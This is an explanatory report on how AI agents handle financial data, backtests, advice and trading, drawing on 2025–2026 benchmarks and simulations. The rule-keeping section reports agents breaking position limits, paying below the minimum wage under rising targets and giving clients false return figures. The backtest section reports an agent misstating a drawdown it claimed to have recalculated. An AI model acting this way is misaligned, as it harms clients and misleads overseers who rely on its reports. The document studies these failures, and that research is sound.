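The unadjusted series shows the prices at which people traded. The adjusted series divides every price before the split by ten, so that old and new prices are comparable. An agent that fetches the unadjusted series could read the split as a 90% crash and advise the investor to sell, or set off a rule that sells any share after a 20% fall. The API would return no error, because it supplied the data the agent requested.

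Some mistakes with splits are harder to spot. If the agent multiplies the new price by the old number of shares, it values the holding at $4,000. If XYZ earned $20 per old share, its price was 20 times its earnings before the split and still is afterwards. But dividing the new $40 price by the old $20 earnings gives a ratio of 2, which makes XYZ look very cheap. The apparent fall in price also distorts measures of risk. Shares whose price normally varies by 20% a year would appear to vary by about 92%, and an agent that buys less of riskier shares would buy far too few of them.

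Adjusted prices can mislead too, when an agent tests how a strategy would have performed in the past. A year before the split, XYZ might have traded at $300, which today's adjusted series shows as $30. An agent testing the rule "buy shares that cost less than $50" would buy XYZ on that date, although no investor following the rule could have done so. The adjusted price reflects a split that had not happened yet, so using it here violates point-in-time correctness, the requirement that each decision use only information available on its date. The agent therefore needs adjusted prices to calculate returns and unadjusted prices to apply a rule about price levels.

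### Restated accounts, fiscal years and currencies

Company accounts raise the same problem when a company corrects them. Suppose XYZ reports a profit of $100 million in February 2025 and restates it as $70 million in September. A database that keeps only the latest figure will then return $70 million, which is right for someone who wants to know what XYZ earned. But if an agent uses that figure to test what an investment strategy would have done in March 2025, the strategy will avoid a company that looked healthy at the time. The test will then overstate how well the strategy avoids bad companies.

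Agents can also confuse fiscal years, because companies end them in different months. Microsoft's fiscal 2025 ended in June 2025 and Salesforce's ended in January 2025, so an agent that matches their accounts by label compares periods five months apart. People make such mistakes too. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025), whose questions were written by finance experts and reviewed by other experts, includes a sample question about Salesforce's revenue for the quarter ended December 31, 2024, but Salesforce's quarters end in January, April, July and October. An agent might match the experts' answer by silently using the nearest quarter and fail to match it by pointing out the error.

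Confusing currencies or units causes errors of very different sizes. The toy maker Pop Mart's shares trade in Hong Kong dollars, but its accounts are in yuan, so an agent that divides the share price by reported earnings per share without converting currencies gets a ratio that is roughly 10% too high. Accounts may also be in thousands or millions, and confusing the two makes a figure wrong by a factor of 1,000. A reader would probably notice revenue that is 1,000 times too high, but could easily miss the error in the ratio.

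### Data too old for the question

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *FinToolBench* whether agents choose data that are recent enough. They collected 760 free financial tools and labelled them by how often their data change: in real time, daily, when a company files a report, at other intervals, or never. The labels reveal calls that succeed but return data that may be too old for the question, as when a user asks for the current exchange rate and the agent calls a tool that updates once a day.

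Four models attempted 295 questions that required tools. Depending on the model, they made at least one call with unsuitable timing on 33% to 46% of the questions for which they used a tool, even though each tool's description included a timing label. Mismatches became more common when Lu and colleagues removed the labels, so the labels help but are not enough to prevent mismatches.

The models were small or old, and one of them, GPT-4o, used a tool on only 23% of the questions. Another language model assigned the labels and judged the mismatches, with a single judgment per call. The labels describe a tool in general, not the data it returns on a given day, so this test would not count a mismatch if a tool labelled as real-time returned a 15-minute-old quote. Market Data's service returns such quotes even when the request specifies live mode.

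An agent also has to decide when a price it already has is too old. A quote from the start of a conversation may be useless an hour later, but it remains unchanged in the text the model reads. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026) compared models' decisions about using tools with people's sense of how much time had passed. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65% on a normalised measure of agreement with people. Instructions in the prompt helped most models only a little. Further training was more promising.

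The agent also needs today's date. Bigeard and colleagues put it in their prompt because models otherwise tended to guess it, sometimes wrongly. An agent that uses last year's date could retrieve last year's annual report and describe it as the latest.

### From the right tool to the right answer

Their test is now mainly of historical interest. It has 537 questions about American companies' official filings, such as whether a chip maker's revenue beat its managers' forecast. Agents could search the web and the regulator's database of filings, save documents and extract passages from them. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 46.8%, averaged over nine types of question. Each question took o3 about 3 minutes and cost $3.79, compared with about 17 minutes and $25.66 for a human expert.

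Bigeard and colleagues' method of separating service failures from agent errors is still useful. When a data service refused a request because the agent had sent too many, the software waited and tried again, up to eight times, and did not count an agent error. When the agent supplied a wrong argument or requested more text than the model could read, the software counted an agent error and returned the error message to the model. Without this separation, a busy data service could lower a good agent's score. But the resulting score measures how well the agent performs when its data nearly always arrive eventually. A trading agent may not have time for eight attempts, so its operator would need to measure service failures too.

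The separation also showed that models respond differently to their own errors. GPT-4o Mini made about 25 calls per question, the most of any model, and often repeated a failing search without changing it. Llama 4 Maverick made fewer than two calls on average and sometimes tried to extract information from documents that did not exist.

*FinMCP-Bench* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' choice of tools more closely than earlier tests had. Its 613 cases, built from the logs of an assistant in a Chinese investment app, involve 65 tools. Some cases are real requests and others are synthetic ones that financial experts reviewed. Six open models from 2025 had to choose the same tools as a reference solution. On requests that needed one tool, the best model matched the reference exactly in 66% of cases. The best exact-match rate was 11% on requests that needed several tools, which averaged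 about seven calls, and 4% in conversations with several turns.

Requiring an exact match is strict, because an agent may reach a good answer by another route. The test is lenient in other ways. Zhu and colleagues did not grade the answers, since many of the requests had no single correct one. They compared the tools but not the arguments, so an agent that looked up the right kind of data for the wrong fund would get full marks. In conversations, each turn also started from a correct history, so an early mistake could not affect later turns.

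*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, April 2026) also grades what agents do after a tool call. The study gave 13 models 800 tasks and access to 247 tools from Financial Modeling Prep, a provider of prices, company accounts and financial ratios. It compared each run with a reference run that experts had checked. It graded tool choice with an F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's tools that were right with the share of the right tools that it used. A perfect score is 1. A language model graded other aspects from 1 to 5, including how well the agent used the data it received and whether its final answer was correct.

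| Model | Tool choice (F1) | Use of returned data (1 to 5) | Correctness of answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.896 | 3.23 | 2.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | 2.68 | 2.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.804 | 2.89 | 3.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.799 | 3.13 | 2.65 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 0.729 | 2.22 | 2.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.687 | 1.85 | 1.61 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.109 | 1.03 | 1.47 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on both tool choice and data use, but its data use score was only 3.23. A 3 for data use means the agent used some of the information but missed key figures the tools had returned. A 3 for correctness means significant information in the answer was wrong or missing, and no model averaged above 3. A bank that evaluated agents only by whether they called the right tools would therefore greatly overestimate how often their answers were right.

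Some of the wrong answers may have come from tool calls with the wrong arguments. The F1 score appears to compare only which tools an agent called and how often, so an agent that requested the income statement for the wrong fiscal year could still score well. Efficiency measures can be even more misleading. Qwen3.5 9B had perfect scores for avoiding unnecessary steps and repeated calls because it hardly used the tools.

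Cao and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by drawing 45% of the tasks from those a leading model had already failed, so the scores do not reflect performance on ordinary requests. The reference runs came from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have raised those models' scores for tool choice. The scores also depend on the grader. A second language model ranked the 13 models in almost the same order, but the highest score it gave for data use was 2.84, compared with 3.23 from the first. Human graders checked three of the measures, but not data use. Both language models' grades show a gap between choosing tools and using their data, but its exact size is uncertain.

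Training narrowed the gap for one model, Qwen3 32B. Learning to imitate good reference runs raised its F1 score from 0.33 to 0.60 but did not improve its answers, partly because 44% of its runs ended without an answer. A second stage trained it to prefer the reference runs to its own worse attempts. The share of runs without an answer then fell to 6%, and answer quality rose from 1.93 to 2.71. For a smaller model, the second stage made answers slightly worse.

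Newer agents still sometimes contradict the data they retrieve. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and software on 230 requests from real users. When asked for an analysis of Pop Mart, an agent running Kimi K3 retrieved a report that the shares had fallen 18% since the start of the year, to HK$153.70, and a later price of HK$155.10. Together these imply a fall of about 17%. The agent told the user that the shares were up 16.6%. It may have just lost a minus sign, but an investor would think the shares had had a good year instead of a poor one.

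Zhou and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if nothing the agent retrieved supports it and outside evidence contradicts it. At least one such claim appeared in 0.9% of responses from the most reliable combination, which used GPT-6 Astra, and in 47% from the least reliable. This measure leaves out errors that start in the data. If a tool returns a wrong price and the agent repeats it, the claim counts as grounded because the agent had a source. The overall quality score can still fall if the grader notices the error. An agent with a low hallucination rate rarely invents facts but may still use data that are wrong for the question.

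### Backtests that a satisfied investor accepted

A backtest applies a trading strategy to past data to estimate how it would have performed. An agent running one must avoid all the traps above at once, over thousands of prices, and the investor usually sees only a summary. Cao, Peng and colleagues published a test of agents' backtesting in *FINCosmos* (November 2026).

A language model plays an investor whose strategy has six parts, including which shares to buy, when to be in the market and how to limit losses. The investor opens with a vague request and gives further details only if the agent asks. The agent must then find its own data using the web and the same provider's 247 tools, write the backtest and deliver a report. It may not use data from after a cutoff date. The investor mentions the cutoff in plain words but does not say that anyone will check.

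Four agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, each attempted ten tasks three times, for a total of 120 sessions. Another 30 sessions used Claude Opus 5.5 without tools. To pass, a session had to satisfy a simulated investor and fail none of 15 critical checks. None of the 150 sessions passed, although the investor was satisfied with 35 (23%).

Four of the requirements follow the order of the work. The table shows how many of the 120 agent sessions met each one.

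| Requirement | Met this requirement | Met this and all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| The strategy is the one the investor wanted | 25 | 25 |
| No data come from after the cutoff | 55 | 15 |
| No trade uses information from its future | 63 | 14 |
| The recorded trades reproduce the reported returns | 0 | 0 |

More sessions failed at the first step than at any other. The agents asked about only 54% to 64% of the details that the investor had not volunteered, and they usually guessed the rest wrongly. Ten more sessions failed at the cutoff, where a single row of later data was enough to fail. For the third requirement, a program checked that each trade came at least a day after the signal that prompted it, and that the company had already published any accounts the agent used. If a backtest lets a strategy buy on Tuesday based on Tuesday's closing price, the strategy can profit from news that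 no real buyer could have acted on in time.

An agent could fail a date check either by using future data or by delivering no data to check. The model without tools failed the cutoff requirement in all 30 sessions because it delivered no data. Date checks can also miss future data. If a database stores XYZ's restated profit under the original announcement date, the restated figure would appear to have been available since then.

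Missing evidence also explains most of the failures on the last requirement. Of the 35 sessions that satisfied the investor, 29 lacked the trade record or the prices needed to recalculate the returns. A program could recalculate them at least partly in five sessions, and none matched the report. The experiment does not show that all the reported returns were false, but most could not be verified, and an investor should not rely on them.

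In one session with Kimi Code, the investor was satisfied with the work but missed two errors. The investor wanted a strategy that buys shares after short-term falls, in the hope that they recover. The agent built one that ranks shares by how much they rose over the previous 21 days, which is close to the opposite. It also reported the largest loss from a peak as 18.96% and said it had recalculated this from its own results. Those results show a loss of 21.91%, above the investor's 20% limit.

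Reading the report more carefully would still have missed faults. In Cao and colleagues' study, 17 of the 35 sessions passed the critical checks that a language model judged from the conversation and report, but programs that recalculated results from the delivered files found faults in all 17. The choice of grader also changed the ranking of the agents. The investor was satisfied with ten sessions each from Codex and Gemini CLI, but eight of the Codex sessions and none of the Gemini sessions passed the language model's checks.

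The zero pass rate partly reflects how strict the test is. Nearly every agent session failed two checks on whether the delivered files were complete. Without those checks, 2 of the 150 sessions would have passed, although the returns in both did not match the report. The agents might also do better with more time, since 70% of their turns reached the limit of 300 seconds per turn. The ten tasks cover only American shares, and repeating each one three times adds less evidence than new tasks would. But faults in the test explain few of the failures. Two finance experts who reviewed 60 sessions attributed 53 failures to the agent, three to the simulated investor and four to the grading.

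### Practice with feedback

Cao and colleagues gave Claude Code a memory that lasted between sessions and let it repeat each task with feedback on its scores. For most scores that could have revealed the investor's strategy, the feedback gave no reasons. The agent failed every task on its first attempt but eventually passed all ten. It needed a median of 34.5 sessions per task (range 12 to 132) and 506 sessions in total.

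It learned, in part, which files to deliver, such as a record of trades with the price of each. An investor could ask for these at the start. In six of the ten tasks, the last fault to disappear was an ambiguous strategy, in which at least one rule had no single definition that a program could carry out. For example, two programmers given a rule to sell "when the trend weakens" could write different backtests and get different returns.

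The improvement may not carry over to new tasks, because the agent practised on the same task until it passed. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that repeated scores can reveal information about the hidden strategy, and they did not report how the trained agent performed on a strategy it had never seen. A real investor would also be unlikely to accept 34 failed attempts, or to have a program that could identify them as failures.

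## Experiments on financial advice and rule-keeping

An agent can call the right function with the right arguments, using current data, and still place a trade it should not. Suppose it manages a fund worth £10 million, of which £1.8 million is in XYZ shares. It buys another £500,000 of XYZ at the correct price, and the broker confirms the order. XYZ now makes up 23% of the fund, but the fund's rules allow only 20%.

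This kind of cap, called a position limit, restricts how much of a portfolio can be in a single investment. If XYZ became worthless, a fund at the 20% limit would lose a fifth of its value, which is serious but survivable.

Advice can also be accurate but unsuitable for the client. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, explain that suitability depends on both the client's willingness to take risk and her capacity to bear losses. A client may enjoy taking risks but need all her savings next year to buy a house. An agent that recommends a stock fund to her may quote every price and fee correctly, but if the market falls 30%, she can't buy the house.

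Fixing data-retrieval errors would not prevent either of these mistakes. Checking a position limit takes one division, so ordinary code outside the model can block the XYZ trade. Suitability is harder to check because it depends on facts about the client that she may not have mentioned.

### Breaking a rule to meet a target

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduces EconSafeBench, a test of when agents break such rules. It has 828 invented cases in which an agent manages a portfolio, quotes prices as a dealer, advises clients and prices loans, sets wages, or sets prices for an online platform. Violations include breaking a numerical limit, deceiving someone, discriminating and misusing private data. The agent acts through tool calls. Code checks most of them against the rule, and a language model judges violations that depend on wording.

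All eight models broke rules, and the share of executed actions that did so ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. For GPT-5.4 it was 10.7%.

These rates exclude cases in which the agent took no action. An agent that always refused would break no rules, so counting refusals as compliance would make a useless agent look perfectly safe. For example, when users asked for an illegally low wage, GLM-5 took no action in 71% of cases. It set an illegal wage in 17% of all cases, which was 57% of the cases in which it acted. The 17% figure indicates how often harm would occur, and the 57% figure indicates how far an employer could trust the wages the agent did set.

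Ling and colleagues tested the same decision under pressure from three sources. In some cases, the agent had only a performance target, such as a return to achieve. In others, the user openly asked it to break the rule. In the rest, the user's request was legitimate, but someone else, such as a manager or client, pressed the agent to break the rule. The source of pressure made a large difference for the position limit.

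| Trades that broke the position limit | Return target only | User asks for a breach | Someone else presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 42% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31% | 0% | 12% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 0% | 81% |

No model broke the limit when a user asked it to, but two did so in more than 90% of cases when they had only a return target. A bank that tested its agent only by sending it forbidden requests would have passed all eight models on this rule. A request to exceed the limit may draw the model's attention to it, while a model pursuing a return has to check the limit without being prompted. The experiment does not test this explanation. Each combination of rule and pressure also had only about 16 different cases, each run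 three times, so even no recorded breaches is compatible with a breach rate of about 17%.

The pattern also depends on the rule. This table gives the lowest and highest rates among the eight models for three other violations.

| Violation | Target only | User asks | Someone else presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a client a false figure for a product's past return | 31–71% | 0–12% | 0–100% |
| Recommending a product too risky for the client | 0–19% | 0–81% | 0–88% |
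| Setting a wage below the legal minimum | 0–25% | 44–100% | 0–77% |

False returns follow the same pattern as the position limit, but illegal wages follow the opposite pattern. Over the whole test, six of the eight models broke rules more often when a user asked them to than when they were given only a target. A test therefore needs all three kinds of pressure, because none reliably reveals the failures that the others cause.

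The suitability results were better. Seven of the eight models recommended products that were too risky for the client only when someone other than the user pressed them to, and then in at most 21% of cases. All the higher rates came from the eighth model, Qwen2.5 7B. But the cases state the client's risk tolerance, so the agent only has to compare two risk levels and doesn't have to find out what the client needs.

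### Targets that keep rising

An agent that manages money makes many decisions in a row, often while its employer raises its targets. Ling and colleagues ran each model for 30 periods with a memory of earlier periods, and raised its target after periods 10 and 20. In matched control runs, the target stayed at its initial level.

In the control runs, no agent broke the position limit. In the runs with rising targets, none broke it in the first ten periods. The next target was higher than any permitted trade could achieve, and the agents then broke the limit in 87.5% of their trades on average. Seven of the eight models jumped from 0% to at least 90%. A supervisor watching for a gradual rise in violations would have had no warning.

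The agents resisted more often when they set wages. In the last ten periods, the cost target implied monthly pay of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never paid below the minimum. The other five paid below it in 47% to 100% of their decisions in those periods.

Only the target differed between the runs, so the higher target caused the violations. But the agent could meet that target only by breaking the rule, so the experiment does not show how agents respond to a target that is difficult but legally achievable.

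The long runs also show how much the results depend on the set-up. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the position limit in only 2% of single decisions with a return target, but in 90% to 100% of trades once the rising target became impossible to meet legally. GPT-5.4-mini broke the limit in 92% of the single decisions but never in the control runs, although it had a return target in both. A bank therefore could not use any of these percentages to predict how often a model would break limits in its own trading.

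### How far the results apply

A language model wrote the cases, a second one graded them, and Ling and colleagues reviewed the result. They took the rules from real laws but deliberately simplified the markets, so the agents saw far less other information than a working trader does. This could make the rule easier to notice than in real work, or the pressure to break it unusually strong.

The sources of pressure also overlap. Ling and colleagues print one full case from the "target only" group, in which the agent is supposed to face pressure only from a target. Its instructions also include a draft pay plan with an illegal starting wage of 2,180 yuan and a vice president's warning that higher pay could freeze two of the 20 jobs. Qwen2.5 7B still raised the wage to exactly 2,320 yuan. If other cases resemble this one, some violations in the group may be responses to pressure from people.

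The choice of models is a bigger limitation. The two that broke the position limit in over 90% of single decisions are both small, and o3-mini dates from early 2025. The experiment included none of the leading models of late 2026. A larger model, GPT-5.4, still broke the limit in every trade of the last 20 periods. The experiment shows that a capable agent can break a rule without anyone asking it to, but not how often today's best agents would.

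All these agents received data that was not meant to deceive them. In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead gave financial agents hostile input, and every model they tested was vulnerable to some attacks.

### Does the advice fit the client?

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could begin by asking what a client wants, as human advisers usually do. They recruited 64 people at a university, and each played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, interviewed the participant and then discussed four companies' shares with them. The participant then ranked the shares, and the researchers compared the ranking with an expert's.

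The model identified 70% of the investors' preferences, compared with 85% for a human expert and 50% for guessing. It did about as well as the expert with growth-seeking investors but scored only 53% with risk-taking ones. Some participants confused terms such as "growth" and "value" shares, and the model sometimes invented preferences for participants who gave contradictory answers.

A failed interview seemed to make the later advice harmful. The measure was the correlation between the participant's ranking and the expert's (1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated, −1 if one reverses the other). It was 0.11 when the adviser knew nothing about the client. With information from the interview, it was 0.48 if the model had identified most of the preferences and −0.23 if it had not. The −0.23 probably comes from only about seven people, so the direction of the effect is plausible but its size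 is very uncertain. The model was also small and is now old.

Later studies used stronger models. Ross and Lo gave GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 the details of 1,000 invented clients and a menu of 20 investments. They fitted simpler statistical models to predict each portfolio from the client's details. In predicting the allocation to stocks, stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the weight for GPT-4o and 55% for the full version of GPT-5.4. Age, income and when the client would need the money mattered much less. By this measure, GPT-4o's stock allocations depended mostly on clients' willingness to take risk and little on their capacity to take it. Ross and Lo do not say how much weight risk tolerance should have, so GPT-5.4's 55% is harder to judge.

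Relying on a single answer about risk tolerance is risky because people answer inconsistently. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used an American survey that asked the same people twice, two years apart, how much financial risk they would take. The second time, 41% chose a different answer from the four options. Bakshi and colleagues then gave seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the profiles of 800 of these households, changing only the risk answer. Changing that answer moved the recommended share in stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical request moved it by at most about 4 points on average.

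For a client with £100,000, a 30-point change moves £30,000 into or out of stocks. Some of that shift may be right, because advice should change when people's attitudes do. One survey also came before the 2008 financial crisis and the other after it, although a separate study without a crisis gave similar results. Human advisers respond to stated risk tolerance too, but Bakshi and colleagues cite research in which a model responded about three times as strongly.

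The researchers tried three remedies. The first was to warn the models that the client's risk answer was unreliable. This made the advice steadier, but it also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who said they wanted no risk, which is unsuitable for anyone who really wants none. The second remedy was to add the client's answers to three questions about everyday investments, such as how likely she was to put 10% of her income into a growth fund. Most models' advice then moved less when the risk answer changed, but it also differed less between clients, and the models recommended fewer stocks overall. The third remedy was to ask the client whether a changed answer was deliberate. Without this question, changing the risk answer by one level moved the advice by 33.5 points. With it, the advice moved by only 1.9 points if the client said the change was a mistake,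 and by slightly more than 33.5 points if she confirmed it. But the clients' replies were scripted and perfectly clear, and real clients may be as confused as some of the participants in Takayanagi and colleagues' study.

### Compared with people

Imperfect advice may still be better than what people would otherwise get. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which nine models and 190 professional advisers assessed the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the professionals did and adjusted less to each client's circumstances. Over 20 years, the most cautious model's portfolios would turn £100,000 into an estimated £189,100, compared with £230,700 for the advisers' average recommendation. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the advisers' figure to £190,300,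 almost the same as the model's. The professionals also tended to recommend what they would choose for themselves.

Many people have no financial adviser. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice, sent versions of these to GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen if people followed its answers throughout their lives. Most would follow standard financial guidance more closely than they do now. Nearly everyone would hold diversified stock funds and have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30.

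The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. After a job loss, GPT-5.2 recommended sharp spending cuts even to people with enough savings to avoid them. It also recommended more stocks to men than to women. About two-thirds of that gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, but the rest appeared when Choukhmane and colleagues changed only the stated gender in otherwise identical requests. A client who sees only her own advice could not detect the gap.

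### Can clients tell good advice from bad?

Participants in Takayanagi and colleagues' study could not reliably tell better advisers from worse ones. They rated how well each adviser understood their needs on a scale of 1 to 7. The adviser that had their interview answers scored 5.72, and the one that had no information about them scored 5.76. In a second comparison, participants were more willing to use a cheerful, outgoing adviser than a careful one. The cheerful adviser tended to stress an investment's strengths and overlook serious drawbacks, and participants' rankings matched the expert's less closely after they talked to it.

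*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) also found that presentation mattered. In the experiment, 285 American adults read the same recommendations written in the style of an AI system, an expert or an online community. Style had the strongest effect on how they judged the message and its safety, and they liked the expert style best even when no label named the source. Language models can easily write in that style whether or not their advice is sound.

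*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) measured what people do with bad advice when their own money is at stake. Participants chose how much to invest per period, up to 100 units, and then picked one of two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. If the index stayed flat, 50 units would be worth 43.7 after fees in A and 42.7 in B, while 100 units would be worth 89.2 in A and 91.2 in B. The better fund therefore depends on how much a person invests, whatever the market does, but most people would need a calculator to work out which one it is.

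Greubel and colleagues instructed a chatbot running GPT-5 mini to promote either the better or the worse fund. Other participants got advice from a person who earned a commission if they chose the promoted fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed financial interest | 90% | 35% |
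| Person without financial training | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. Good advice from the chatbot helped many people, and bad advice misled many who would have chosen well on their own. Telling participants about the bank's interest made no significant difference. The professionals were nearly as persuasive as the chatbot, but only 200 investors received their advice, so that comparison is less certain.

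Greubel and colleagues told the chatbot to give bad advice, so their experiment does not measure how often models do so by mistake. When they asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. But an agent that misreads a fee could argue for the wrong fund as fluently as this chatbot did, and a client would have little reason to doubt it. Knowing more about investing may not be enough protection. Participants who invested at least 67 units tended to have better financial knowledge, and 88% of them chose the better fund without help, but only 48% did when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

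## Simulated markets and code audits: trading agents in volatile conditions

A price quote can go out of date while an agent is still deciding how to use it. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular academic design in which several language-model roles debate each trade. The median decision took more than 240 seconds, even with the smallest model and the shortest reasoning setting. A four-minute delay seldom matters on an ordinary day to an investor who holds shares for months, but it matters much more when prices are moving fast.

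Volatility is the usual size of a price's ups and downs. If price changes are random, the typical error in an old quote grows in proportion to volatility and to the square root of the quote's age. A four-minute-old quote is typically off by about 0.13% for a share with a volatility of 20% a year, and by 0.64% for one with a volatility of 100%. In a crash, most changes go the same way, so the error can reach several percent.

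### A sale that arrives four minutes late

Suppose an agent manages 1,000 shares of XYZ. The price is steady at $52.50 until 13:55 and then falls by 50 cents a minute. At 14:00 the agent fetches a live quote of $50.00 and starts to reason. It decides to sell and expects $50,000, but its order reaches the market at 14:04, when the price is $48.00. Few buyers are left, and they take 300 shares at $48.00, 300 at $47.90 and 400 at $47.70.

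The investor receives $47,850, which is $2,150 less than the shares were worth at the quoted price. The delay cost $2,000 and the shortage of buyers cost $150. No call failed, because the quote was correct when the agent fetched it and the broker carried out the order. If the price is back at $50 by 14:15, the investor would have been better off if the agent had not sold.

The agent could instead have set a minimum price of $49.90. Nobody would then have bought the shares, and the investor would still own them as the price fell. If the agent mistook the broker's acceptance of the order for a completed sale, it would also base its next decision on cash it did not have. If its quotes were delayed by 15 minutes, the agent would not see the fall until after 14:10.

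Evidence from trading agents suggests that timing matters in general. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), delaying agents' trades by several days consistently worsened their results, though these delays are much longer than the ones considered here. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied agents that their own laboratory runs on cryptocurrency markets. In one comparison, two identical set-ups ran on schedules 15 minutes apart, and one lost $88 while the other gained $21.

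The agents did not take smaller positions to allow for faster price changes. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 completed positions into six groups by volatility, which was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest. The median leverage was 5 in every group. At that leverage, $1,000 of the investor's money controls a $5,000 position, and a 1% fall in the position's value loses 5% of the investor's money. The share of positions that ended in liquidation, a forced closure after heavy losses, rose from 0.7% in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile.

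### What the published code leaves out

A trading program can contain such losses with a stop-loss, which sells a holding once its loss reaches a set level, or with a position limit. Either can be a hard limit if ordinary code enforces it. Wang and Saxena looked for these controls in 15 published designs selected from 127 papers. Two reviewers rated each paper, and none of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model.

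Seven of the designs had an official code release. Claude Sonnet 5.5 audited each release three times, citing the lines of code behind its judgments, and a separate program searched for patterns such as risk limits and calls to brokers. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the model writes a stop-loss value into its report, but no code acts on it. FinAgent includes a stop-loss strategy that the program never runs. QuantAgent's paper describes a stop-loss and a separate agent to monitor risk, but its code contains neither.

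This leaves compliance to the model, and single agents sometimes exceed the position limits in their instructions. But none of the seven releases contains code that sends orders to a broker, so none can lose real money as published. The danger arises when a developer connects one to a brokerage account and assumes that the code includes the risk controls described in the paper. The auditing model also saw the reviewers' ratings of the papers, which may have influenced its own ratings.

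*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 trading-agent studies and found that only 47 reported how the system's orders were executed. A backtest that assumes every order fills at the quoted price would credit the XYZ agent with the full $50,000.

### Three models and one false headline

Wang and Saxena next tested how three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, handle a single holding. They asked each model for three separate decisions on each of 108 market snapshots. Each snapshot showed recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, which the investor had either just bought or owned at a 3% loss. Half of the snapshots included a false, unsourced report that the US securities regulator was investigating the company's accounts.

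DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the headline appeared, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Without the headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek sold after large price falls if the holding was already losing money, and Gemini often bought after a fall but sometimes sold at a loss.

The researchers also replayed real hoaxes. In 2000, a false press release cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold the whole holding every time they read an adapted version. When given a false tweet about Barack Obama, posted from a hacked account in 2013, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions. Most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the news a hoax. When "the President" replaced Obama's name, Gemini sold in 96% of decisions. It had apparently recognized the event from the name, so a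 test based on famous events can make an agent look more careful than it is.

Each request was for one order, so the models could not look for a second source. Some agents with a search tool might have checked the news before trading. Luna held its shares in nearly all decisions about two of the hoaxes, and its stated reason was usually that the news needed confirmation.

### From single sales to a crash

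One investor selling 300 shares hardly affects the price. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Wang and Saxena simulated this in a market with one stock whose true value stays at $100.

In this market, value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100. If other traders sell steadily, the price falls until the value traders are buying as fast as the others sell. An investor who sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes is selling 200 a second, which should push the price down by about $2.50. The simulated fall was 2.6%.

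Four hundred agents with 300 shares each also own 120,000 shares, but they sell them much faster. Each agent decides once every 240 seconds and sells everything in one order. The headline reaches 14 out of 15 agents, so if they all sell, they sell about 470 shares a second for four minutes. That is enough to lower the price by nearly $6, and orders that arrive together briefly push it lower. The deepest fall averaged 9.6%.

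Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. Their reference point is the 2010 flash crash, in which the US market fell about 9% and recovered within the hour. The false headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, it caused one in every run for all three models.

Agents could also make a crash worse without any false news. A large seller alone caused a fall of 9.2%, about the size of the 2010 crash. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the fall reached 17.3%. The first price falls put the agents' holdings at a loss, some of them sold, and their sales led others to sell. With Gemini agents, the fall reached only 10.8%, and Luna agents had no effect because they did not trade on prices alone. The DeepSeek figure is based on nine answers for each market situation. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers,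 the result was usually between 15.8% and 18.1%.

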